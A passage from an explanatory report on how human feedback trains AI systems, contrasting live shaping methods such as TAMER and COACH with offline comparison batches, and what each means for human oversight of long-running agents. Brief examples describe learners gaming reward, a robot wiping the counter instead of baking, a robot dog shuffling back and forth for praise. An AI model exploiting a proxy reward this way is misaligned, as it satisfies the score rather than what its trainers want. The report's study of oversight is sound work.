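# What oversight lost when human feedback moved from live interaction to offline comparisons

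## How people train an AI by judging what it does

Training from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people teach an AI system by judging its behavior, instead of writing out rules or demonstrating every move. A person marks an action as good or bad, or picks the better of two results, and a training procedure adjusts the system to do more of what people approve of. The methods suit tasks whose goal is easy to recognize but hard to write down. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who usually can't match the athlete's performance but can still give useful feedback.

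Several early research systems learned from people who watched them act and scored them on the spot. To train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, companies usually collected large sets of paired answers, paid people to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained the model afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces this change from TAMER, a method in which people scored a program's actions as it worked, through a 2017 experiment in which people compared short recordings of programs playing video games, to OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI largely reused for ChatGPT. Developers now use human preferences in only one of several training stages, mainly for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as tone. They also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as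 mathematics.

### Learner, policy and reward

Imagine a simulated robot in a kitchen on a computer screen. It has flour, eggs, a bowl, a spoon and an oven, and it should end up with a cake in the oven. (Researchers have run a real experiment of this kind, which Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Power to the People*, describe among their case studies.)

At any moment the kitchen is in some state. For example, the flour is in the bowl, the eggs are on the shelf, and the robot is standing in front of the shelf. The learner is the system whose behavior training changes, here the program that controls the robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which gives each available action a probability in each state. When the robot is in front of the shelf, the policy might give 60% to picking up the eggs, 30% to turning toward the oven and 10% to putting down the spoon. Before training,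 the probabilities are close to arbitrary, so the robot mostly moves utensils around aimlessly.

Reward is a number that rates what the learner did. Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by that number: the learner observes the state, acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy toward actions that led to more of it. What counts is the total over a whole attempt, which researchers usually write as

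r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the robot's only reward is one point for getting a cake in the oven, which takes eleven actions, and γ is 0.9. At the first action, that point is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Picking up the flour therefore gets some credit for the cake, though it earned no reward at the time.

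A programmer could write that reward rule in one line, but it would work badly. The robot would get no signal until it stumbled on the complete recipe, and the rule would award the full point for a cake full of eggshell. Someone watching would notice the eggshell, and could also tell that picking up the flour was a sensible start. Human feedback replaces or supplements the written rule with that person's judgment.

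### The same lesson taught in two ways

In the live version of the lesson, one person sits at the screen with a slider. The person drags it up when the robot picks up the flour and down when the robot carries an empty bowl to the oven. Each reaction changes the policy within moments, so the next time the robot stands at the shelf, it is more likely to reach for the eggs. The person sees the new behavior and responds to it. If the robot starts grabbing everything within reach, for example, the person realizes that the praise was too generous and withholds it until the robot picks up something it needs.

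This is live shaping, in which a person reacts while the learner acts and the learner updates during the same session. It is a form of what Amershi and colleagues call interactive machine learning, in which updates are rapid (right after the input), focused (on one aspect of the system) and incremental (small). People with little technical knowledge can then learn by trial and error what their feedback does and adjust their next feedback. In the ordinary workflow, specialists instead rebuild the model between meetings, while the people who know the subject wait through "lengthy and asynchronous iterations".

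The same robot can also be trained without a person in the room. It bakes badly several thousand times while the developer records it. Software cuts the recordings into clips and pairs them. The developer sends these pairs, called a comparison batch, to labelers, who are paid to judge outputs, usually under written instructions. One labeler sees the robot drop an egg in the left-hand clip and stir an empty bowl in the right-hand one, picks the right-hand clip as the lesser failure, and goes on to the next pair. Engineers retrain the robot some weeks later. The labeler never sees the retrained robot and can't tell whether that choice made any difference.

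By then the labelers have left, and their choices cover only a fraction of the situations the robot will meet. To cover the rest, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments. It scores each clip, and training pushes the scores of preferred clips above those of rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before, with this score as the reward, for as many attempts as the developer's budget allows. For a language model, written answers take the place of clips. The model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

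The score is an imperfect substitute for the labelers' judgment. If labelers happened to prefer clips with a clean counter, the robot may learn to wipe the counter and neglect the cake. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for what people want. Developers therefore limit how far training can move the model from its starting point to raise its score.

Actual systems mix features of the live and delayed methods. TAMER built a model of its trainer's scores during the live session, so reward models are not unique to the delayed method. Comparisons can also be made while the learner trains. Zhang and colleagues class the 2017 video-game experiment as "on-line" because a person had to be available during training. Comparing two things and judging them long before the learner changes are separate design choices, and large language models made the combination standard. Even with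 these models the delay varies, because leading ones now go through many rounds of training and a developer can collect new judgments between rounds.

### Oversight and teaching efficiency

Both kitchens use human judgment, but that doesn't necessarily give people oversight of the robot. Oversight here means the ability to see what a system does, judge it, correct it and stop it. An overseer is a person who exercises some of these abilities over a learning system or an agent.

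A person overseeing a robot can see a mistake only if the relevant facts reach them in time. A clip that starts just after a piece of eggshell fell into the bowl leaves out the mistake. Judging takes standards and some knowledge of the task, so someone who has never baked may watch the whole recording and still miss what went wrong. Correcting the mistake can mean either removing that piece of shell or changing the policy so that the robot stops dropping shell into the batter. In live shaping, the person mostly changes the policy. Stopping the robot requires a working switch, the authority to use it, and enough warning to prevent harm such as a kitchen fire.

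A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone watching the robot from behind a glass wall can't intervene, and someone who has a switch to stop the robot but can't see it wouldn't know when to use the switch.

The four abilities summarize fuller definitions that researchers and lawmakers have written for AI systems in use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The EU's AI Act requires comparable abilities for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee such a system must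 be able to monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and halt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure. These rules do not apply yet. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

A labeler fits such definitions rather poorly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in running AI systems, reserves the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared for monitoring and in a position to intervene, though not necessarily involved in every decision. The person at the slider comes fairly close, provided the program also has an off switch. A labeler supplies judgments that training depends on but is not in a position to intervene.

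Comparison training still involves oversight, though. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people follow results in aggregate and redesign or retrain the system. A developer who finds eggshell in a tenth of all cakes, rewrites the labelers' instructions and retrains the robot is doing the slower, systemic kind. The developer may well have all four abilities, while the labeler has roughly one and a half, because they can only see whichever clips arrive and judge between them. So the move to offline comparisons raises the question of who ended up with each ability, as well as whether anyone did.

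Teaching efficiency is how much of the desired behavior a learner acquires for a given amount of human effort. Comparisons can be very efficient. Zhang and colleagues report that people in the 2017 experiment had to give feedback on as little as 1% of the learner's actions. That is an excellent reason to use the method, but it is almost no evidence about whether anybody could have caught and stopped a dangerous action among the other 99%.

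Teaching and oversight can conflict even within a live session. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which a robot learned faster when it chose which examples to ask its human teacher about, but some of the teachers lost track of what they were teaching. Conversely, a person with one hand on the switch may keep a robot from ever burning the oven, yet the robot may still be unable to bake after a thousand attempts. A finding that one form of feedback produces a better model, or that people enjoy giving it, therefore doesn't show how well it supports oversight.

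### Agents and long runs

The distinction mattered less while the main product was a chatbot. Someone asks a question, the model writes an answer, and the reader can usually check it before acting on it. In the standard training setup that Lambert describes, one prompt and one answer likewise make up a complete attempt, and the answer has no effect on what the model faces next. A person therefore had little opportunity to intervene partway through.

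Reinforcement learning textbooks use "agent" for any learner, including the cake robot. From here on, this report uses the word in its narrower everyday sense: an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using a browser. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a similar definition but notes that the field has not agreed on one. An agent that deletes a file at step 12 has to work without it at step 13. Its overseer therefore has the same problem as someone overseeing the cake robot, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and a judgment on the finished result may come too late to be useful.

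How long a person has to watch varies enormously. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, short enough to watch in full. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. In an experiment described in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer gave the company's coding agent an empty project and asked for a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote around 30,000 lines of code. By November 2026, *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a guide for software engineers, was discussing how to build agents for tasks that take days or weeks.

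People are also delegating larger tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because a model produced those estimates and the sample included only users who had agreed to let their queries be used for training. An agent may also work much faster than a person. If it finishes a day's work in twenty minutes, its overseer has a day's worth of decisions to check and only those twenty minutes to change them as the agent works.

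Nobody can approve every step at that pace, and Anthropic argues that effective oversight doesn't require it, so long as a person can intervene when it matters. Live shaping gave people practice at something close to such intervention, because they watched a system act, reacted partway through, and saw what their reaction did. In comparison batches, they chose between finished outputs.

How much less able were people to see, judge, correct and stop the systems they were training after human feedback moved from live sessions to offline comparisons? Which of those lost abilities are worth restoring for agents that act for minutes or hours at a time?

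## How live shaping turns a person's reactions into behavior

A keypress doesn't show whether the person liked the learner's last action, the one before it, or simply the way things were going. A learner that changes during the session therefore needs rules for deciding which action the person meant, whether the reaction rates that action on a fixed scale or compares it with what the learner usually does, and what to do when the person doesn't react. Researchers have tried several sets of rules since 2000. When the rules don't match how people actually give feedback, a learner can abandon behavior that someone has just praised.

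### Cobot

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that they connected to LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talk, play word games and build rooms for one another. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, including staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users to each other, and starting a "roll call", a local game in which everyone who shares some feeling chimes in. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also treated some of LambdaMOO's ordinary gestures as feedback, with a hug counting as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment.

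Cobot's actions were minutes apart, so it could assign each reaction to its most recent action. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training, and they didn't want those people's tastes to determine how Cobot behaved with everyone else.

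They were right about the most active users. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 reacted 20 times or fewer and only 15 reacted 50 times or more. "User M" alone supplied 594 reactions, nearly a fifth of the total. Cobot learned that User M liked roll calls, and its policy for that user gave them a probability of 99%. "User S" reacted 69 times and mostly liked comments on the social scene. The probability of those comments rose to 38%, compared with 11% if Cobot had picked actions at random. For most of the others, Cobot's policy stayed close to random because they had reacted too little or had no consistent preference.

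Over the five months, the average reward per action fell and M and S reacted less and less often, even though Cobot was learning to do what they liked. In reinforcement learning, a falling reward usually means failure. Isbell and colleagues suggest instead that tastes drift, especially where people value novelty, and that satisfied people stop reacting. A developer who watched only the reward total couldn't have told whether a user was bored or satisfied.

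### TAMER: reactions as labels

Cobot used people's reactions as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, which aims to maximize total reward over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that this approach often produces "positive reward cycles". For example, if someone praises a robot dog for each step toward a door but forgets to scold it for stepping back, the dog can earn more praise by shuffling back and forth than by reaching the door.

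TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", treats a trainer's reaction as a label on the action itself, so it doesn't need to add up future praise or discount later rewards. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action leads. For example, someone who praises the kitchen robot for picking up the flour does so because the robot needs it to make the cake.

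Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the trainer's approval of action a in state s. The learner can't see H, so it builds a model of it, Ĥ (pronounced "H-hat"), from the reactions it receives. The program then repeats a short loop:

1. Add up the trainer's keypresses since the last step. Call the total h.
2. If h isn't zero, compare it with the approval that Ĥ predicted for the action, and adjust Ĥ to remove part of the error.
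3. Look at the new state, use Ĥ to predict the approval for each available action, and take the action with the highest prediction.

The last step is greedy, since the learner always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It still explores, because criticism lowers the predicted approval of a bad action until another action ranks higher. This exploration fails when the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

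Timing is a harder problem, because the learner can act faster than a person can react. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris, where the learner placed less than one piece per second and people could easily react to each placement. They also tested it on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top. There the learner chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so by the time they press a key, the learner has already chosen another action.

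TAMER divides each reaction among recent actions according to the probability that each was the target. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that a keypress refers to some moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely.

Say the trainer presses the praise key once, worth +1. Three of the car's actions overlap the window:

- The earliest ran from 0.65 to 0.50 seconds before the press. Only 0.10 seconds of it falls inside the 0.4-second window, so it gets 0.10/0.40, or 25% of the credit.
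- The middle one ran from 0.50 to 0.35 seconds before the press and gets 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%.
- The latest ran from 0.35 to 0.20 seconds before the press and also gets 37.5%.

Suppose Ĥ had predicted approval of 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for these actions. Its prediction for the mixture is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2. The actual reaction was 1, so the error is 0.8. If the program corrects half of each error (a step size of 0.5), each prediction rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × its share of the credit. The prediction for the earliest action rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the middle one from 0.4 to 0.55, and the latest from 0 to 0.15.

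The trainer presumably had one moment in mind, so some of that credit is undeserved. Repetition removes much of the error, because the action that people really like turns up before most of the praise while its neighbors vary. (The example gives every action its own number. Knox and Stone's model instead worked from shared features of the situation, which lets a lesson learned in one place carry over to similar places.)

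After two practice runs, nine people trained programs to play Tetris. By the third game, their programs cleared about 66 lines per game. The best automatic method in the comparison eventually cleared more than 586,000, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned almost nothing in the first 500. Most trainers stopped reacting by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further. In Mountain Car, 19 people trained cars. Over twenty attempts, these cars did better on average than a standard reinforcement learning program, though the cars with the worst trainers did somewhat worse than that program. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task couldn't program, and in Mountain Car the four without a computer science background did as well as the rest.

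A few minutes of feedback from an untrained person can replace hundreds of practice games, but only up to the level of play that the person knows how to ask for. Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of the real experiment.

### Praise depends on what the learner did before

Knox and Stone doubted that people always give the same action the same label, though TAMER's labels would be easiest to learn if they did. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so they designed TAMER to keep updating, but they hadn't tested that expectation.

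For an experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. After every step, the participant moved a slider whose labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats. The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

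The researchers had scripted every walk, so the dog wasn't learning anything. They told each participant in advance that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. On the first two walks, a bad dog went straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared reactions to the first step of that walk. All three groups saw the same step from the same square, so only the dog's history differed.

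| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean reaction to the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (same detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest route) | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour in the bad dog, which used to trample the green, and to punish it in the alright and good dogs. The bad dog's group differed from each of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both), but the alright and good groups didn't differ reliably from each other. This is policy-dependent feedback, meaning feedback on an action that varies with how well the learner has been doing.

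The experiment measured only one step in one tiny maze, and the researchers had primed participants with a description of the dog. Still, it shows that a person may well judge the same action in opposite ways depending on what came before, which a fixed approval function H(s, a) can't represent.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback is also good teaching. A trainer can praise a half-right action while it's an improvement and criticize it later, when the learner could do better. The trainer can also give more praise for bigger improvements and taper it off once the learner behaves well, so that the praise doesn't have to continue indefinitely. Animal trainers use similar techniques.

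### COACH: reactions as comparisons

MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves like this. It takes two definitions to state:

- Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy.
- V(s) is the total it can expect from state s if it follows its current policy right away. It equals the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one.

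The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the learner would normally do in that state. Suppose that at the dog's first step, the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the green 0. A bad dog almost always goes through the green, so V is about 0 and the detour's advantage is +6. For a good dog, V is about 10, so the same detour has an advantage of −4. The sign flips, as it did with the real participants.

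The formula doesn't match people's feedback perfectly. For an alright dog, V is 6 and the detour's advantage is zero, because the dog is doing what it always does. The formula therefore predicts neutral feedback, but people gave that dog a mean of −18.3. They seem to have compared the detour partly with the dog's past behavior and partly with the better route they knew it could take.

#### Deriving the update

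COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", uses the person's reaction in place of the advantage. The derivation starts from a standard result about how to improve a policy. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, π(s, a) for the probability it gives to action a in state s, and ρ for the total discounted reward the learner can expect. The direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest is

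∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that would make action a more likely in s. The formula raises each action's probability in proportion to its value.

The action probabilities in any state always sum to 1, so increases for some actions are matched by equal total decreases for others, and Σₐ ∇π(s, a) is zero. Since V(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it from Q(s, a) leaves the policy gradient unchanged, and A(s, a) can replace Q(s, a).

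A learner in a live session can't add up all states and actions, because it experiences one at a time. It also takes its favorite actions more often than the rest, which would give them extra weight, so the update divides by π(s, a) to compensate. With the person's feedback f standing in for the advantage, the result is

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α sets the size of each change. In most algorithms of this family, a second model called the critic has to estimate the advantage. In COACH, the person is the critic.

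#### Fading praise

The difference from TAMER shows up when praise tapers off. If the kitchen robot in front of the shelf has only two options, picking up the eggs (Q = 10) or turning to the empty oven (Q = 0), and it picks up the eggs with probability p, then V is 10p and the advantage of picking them up is 10 − 10p. A trainer whose praise exactly followed the advantage would give 8 points when the robot picks up the eggs 20% of the time, 5 points at 50%, and 1 point at 90%.

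The table shows the effect of one such reaction at each stage. For COACH, α is 0.1 and θ is a single number, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so the update becomes θ + α · f · (1 − p). For TAMER, the predicted approval starts at zero, carries over from row to row, and moves halfway to each new label.

| Chance of picking up the eggs | Praise | COACH: new chance | TAMER: predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
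| 20% | 8 | 32% | 0 → 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 56% | 4 → 4.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 90.1% | 4.5 → 2.75 |
| nearly 100% | 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely, and smaller praise has a smaller effect. Under TAMER, a small reaction counts as a low rating, so the predicted approval for the eggs drops when praise shrinks, just as the robot has nearly mastered them.

That does no harm as long as every other action scores lower still, but another action may have earned a decent score in a different situation. MacGlashan and colleagues built such a case with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay put when it saw a pink ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it was shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but a single reward for staying caused it to drive forward. To use invented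 numbers, if Ĥ predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving, a reward of 1 could lower the prediction for staying to 3, which would make driving the higher-scoring action.

That is alarming in a method for correcting a system, because the person did nothing wrong. The fault is in an assumption about what praise means, and the trainer could discover it only by watching the robot's next move.

#### On a real robot

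The TurtleBot chose among five movements every 0.033 seconds, so COACH needed its own way of handling delay. It assigned each reaction to the action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds back, and gave some credit to the actions before that. With the ordinary +1 and −1 buttons, this credit halved for roughly every half second further back. With a special +4 button, an action from a minute earlier still received more than 80% of the credit. The trainer could therefore comment on either a single moment or a whole performance.

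COACH learned all five behaviors the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at this one and at another that combined two lessons. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how both algorithms worked and used techniques suited to COACH. The results show that COACH can work on a physical robot, but not how often it would work for other trainers.

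### When the trainer does nothing

People reacted to Cobot only about once in twenty actions, and silence is common in other live training too. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that in several TAMER studies people gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. A learner needs some way to interpret the missing reactions.

TAMER makes no update when h, the trainer's feedback signal, is zero, because the trainer may have looked away or left, satisfied with the result. COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback. This fits its theory, because an action that is no better or worse than usual has an advantage of zero, so the trainer has no reason to comment.

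Loftin and colleagues tried to learn from silence instead. According to Zhang and colleagues, Loftin's group found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mainly punish, and some hardly react. The meaning of silence therefore depends on the trainer. Suppose one trainer praises 80% of correct actions and scolds 10% of mistakes, so that silence follows 20% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes. If the learner initially thought an action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence lowers the chance that it was right to 18% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9)). With a trainer who praises 10% of correct actions and scolds 80% of mistakes, silence raises the chance to 82%.

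Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL, accounts for the trainer's habits and can estimate them during training. It treats each reaction as evidence about which policy the trainer wants, not as an amount of reward. Li and colleagues report that this approach learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number. However, MacGlashan and colleagues note that SABL, like TAMER, assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. If a trainer falls silent because the learner has improved, the silence could look like a loss of approval.

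Instructions can make a trainer's silence less ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the learner would treat silence as approval and told others that it would treat silence as disapproval. Trainers adjusted what they meant by silence, and the learner did well only if it treated silence the way they meant it.

A learner could also use the trainer's facial expressions. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, use TAMER to train a character in a version of Super Mario. Only keypresses affected the learner during these sessions, but cameras recorded the trainers' faces. The researchers then built a model that predicted from a trainer's expression whether they were pressing the positive or the negative key, and in a simulation a learner could learn from those predictions alone.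 The predictions were more accurate when people had been told in advance that their expressions would count, apparently because they exaggerated them. The model was trained on moments when people were pressing keys, so it is less useful for interpreting the face of someone who has stopped reacting.

Silence is the weakest part of live shaping for oversight. The trainer may be silent because they approve, are bored, are distracted or have left, and the learner continues in every case.

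### Larger networks

The early learners depended on hand-built descriptions of their world. The TurtleBot's software, for instance, picked out the colors of the ball and the cylinder before any learning began. Deep neural networks can work from raw images, but they have many more numbers to adjust. They normally need a vast number of examples, and a person supplies only a few dozen reactions.

Zhang and colleagues explain that Deep TAMER, by Warnell and colleagues, limited the amount of human feedback it needed in two ways. The researchers first trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct images, which takes no human feedback. During the live session, the learner stored each reaction and reused it for many updates. Deep TAMER learned to play the Atari game Bowling from screen pixels, and its learners eventually played better than the people who trained them.

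Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) did much the same for COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their learner, Deep COACH, saw images from the building game Minecraft and could move forward, turn left or turn right. One task was to walk to a gold block in a room ten squares wide, and the other was to patrol the room's edge clockwise. It learned each task from fewer than a hundred reactions in 10 to 15 minutes.

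Part of the design serves the trainer more than the learner. Arumugam and colleagues expected people to get frustrated if their feedback had no visible effect, so they kept the policy's probabilities close to even. A few reactions could then change which action was most probable. The learner always took that action, which made its behavior easier to interpret.

Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but needed a lot of feedback before its behavior changed at all. On the patrol task, it sometimes got stuck turning left and right, and in some trials it lost what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but nearly always recovered after a few more updates. Both trainers had co-written the paper, and they ran each learner only five times on one task and three times on the other, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

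If praise means "better than what you usually do", it goes out of date as the learner's usual behavior improves, which makes reusing old reactions awkward for COACH. Deep COACH adjusts each stored example for how much more or less likely the action has become, but it doesn't change the person's original feedback. If a trainer once praised a bad dog for taking a detour, later updates would still treat the detour as praiseworthy, even after the dog had become a good one.

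### What the proofs cover

The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical guarantee that the policy settles at a local optimum, meaning a point where no small change would improve it. The guarantee requires feedback that follows Q or the advantage, and real trainers may do something else. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked what happens under three kinds of feedback:

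- Reward feedback rates only the immediate result of an action.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches what the trainer would have done and 0 otherwise.
- Advantage feedback compares the action with the learner's current behavior.

The original COACH can settle on the wrong policy under reward or policy feedback because it doesn't account for the discount factor γ. For example, suppose going left gives a reward of 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right gives 10 now. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is below 0.6.

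Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. It also applies each reaction equally to all earlier actions in the attempt. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, and the intuition differs for each. With reward feedback, the later reactions credited to an action add up to its long-term value. With policy feedback, a learner gets the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + …, only by matching the trainer at every step. With advantage feedback, later reactions average out to zero because they compare the learner's actions with its own average performance, so only the reaction to the action in question remains.

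Shah and colleagues then ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each method had ten runs of 150 attempts. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with every kind of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback and had some trouble with advantage feedback. It did badly with reward feedback because it takes only the next reaction into account.

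These results show that a trainer who picks a reasonable style of feedback won't get a bad policy just because the algorithm expected another style. But the proofs assume that the trainer applies one style consistently, so they don't cover someone who mixes styles, gets tired or makes mistakes. The people who punished an alright dog for its usual detour weren't giving pure advantage feedback, and Cobot's users changed their tastes.

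### How small the tasks were

Each of these learners had only a few actions to choose from: nine things to say in a chat room, five ways to move a robot, or three ways to move in Minecraft. Outside LambdaMOO, a lesson usually took a few minutes, and the trainer could judge most actions at a glance. Mistakes also did little harm. A bad action might lose a game of Tetris or irritate people in LambdaMOO's Living Room, so it hardly mattered that people could react only after the learner had acted. None of the experiments tested whether a person could teach this way when an error does lasting damage, or when judging a single action takes ten minutes of reading.

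Research on live shaping has continued, though mostly as one technique among many. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods for guiding a learner with signals that can change during training, including interactive human shaping and learning from human preferences. The survey lists as unresolved how quickly such a signal can change before learning becomes unstable. That threshold limits how fast a live trainer can raise their standards in practice.

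## Why large models were trained on comparison batches instead

With COACH, a trainer could teach a TurtleBot a new behavior in under two minutes. But with COACH and similar methods, the learner improves only while the trainer is giving feedback. A program that learns an Atari game from screen images may need thousands of hours of play, and a trainer would have to be present for all of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues considered that infeasible, and wrote that live training would have been too expensive even for the simplest tasks they wanted to try.

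Their own method still needed a person during training, but only for occasional judgments. Two years later, OpenAI researchers applying it to language models found even this too awkward and proposed collecting judgments in batches. So human feedback moved offline in two steps. The first saved human time, and the second made the software and the labelers easier to manage.

### Choosing between two clips

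In the 2017 method, three processes run side by side:

1. The learner acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from recordings of the learner and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the software discards the pair.
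3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far.

Clips avoid the timing problem that TAMER and COACH had to solve. A clip has a fixed beginning and end, so the person judging it can think for five seconds without changing what the answer refers to.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. When the clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, so the researchers looked for the shortest clips in that range.

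#### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into rewards, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip. Call the totals for two clips R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

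Suppose the kitchen robot breaks an egg into the bowl in the first clip and stirs an empty bowl in the second. If the reward model gives the clips totals of 2 and 1, then P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because P depends only on the gap between them. A choice between two clips therefore can't show whether both were good or both were terrible.

Training penalizes the reward model by −log of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the egg and 1.31 if they pick the empty bowl. Training then raises the total for the chosen clip and lowers the total for the other, pushing harder when the model gave the choice a lower probability. The push is 0.27 if the person picks the egg and 0.73 if they pick the empty bowl.

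People sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%, and caps every prediction at 95%. A single mistaken click on an easy pair then distorts the reward model much less.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people to compare pairs of video clips on which these models disagreed. This was supposed to make each answer more informative, but on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

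#### What it cost

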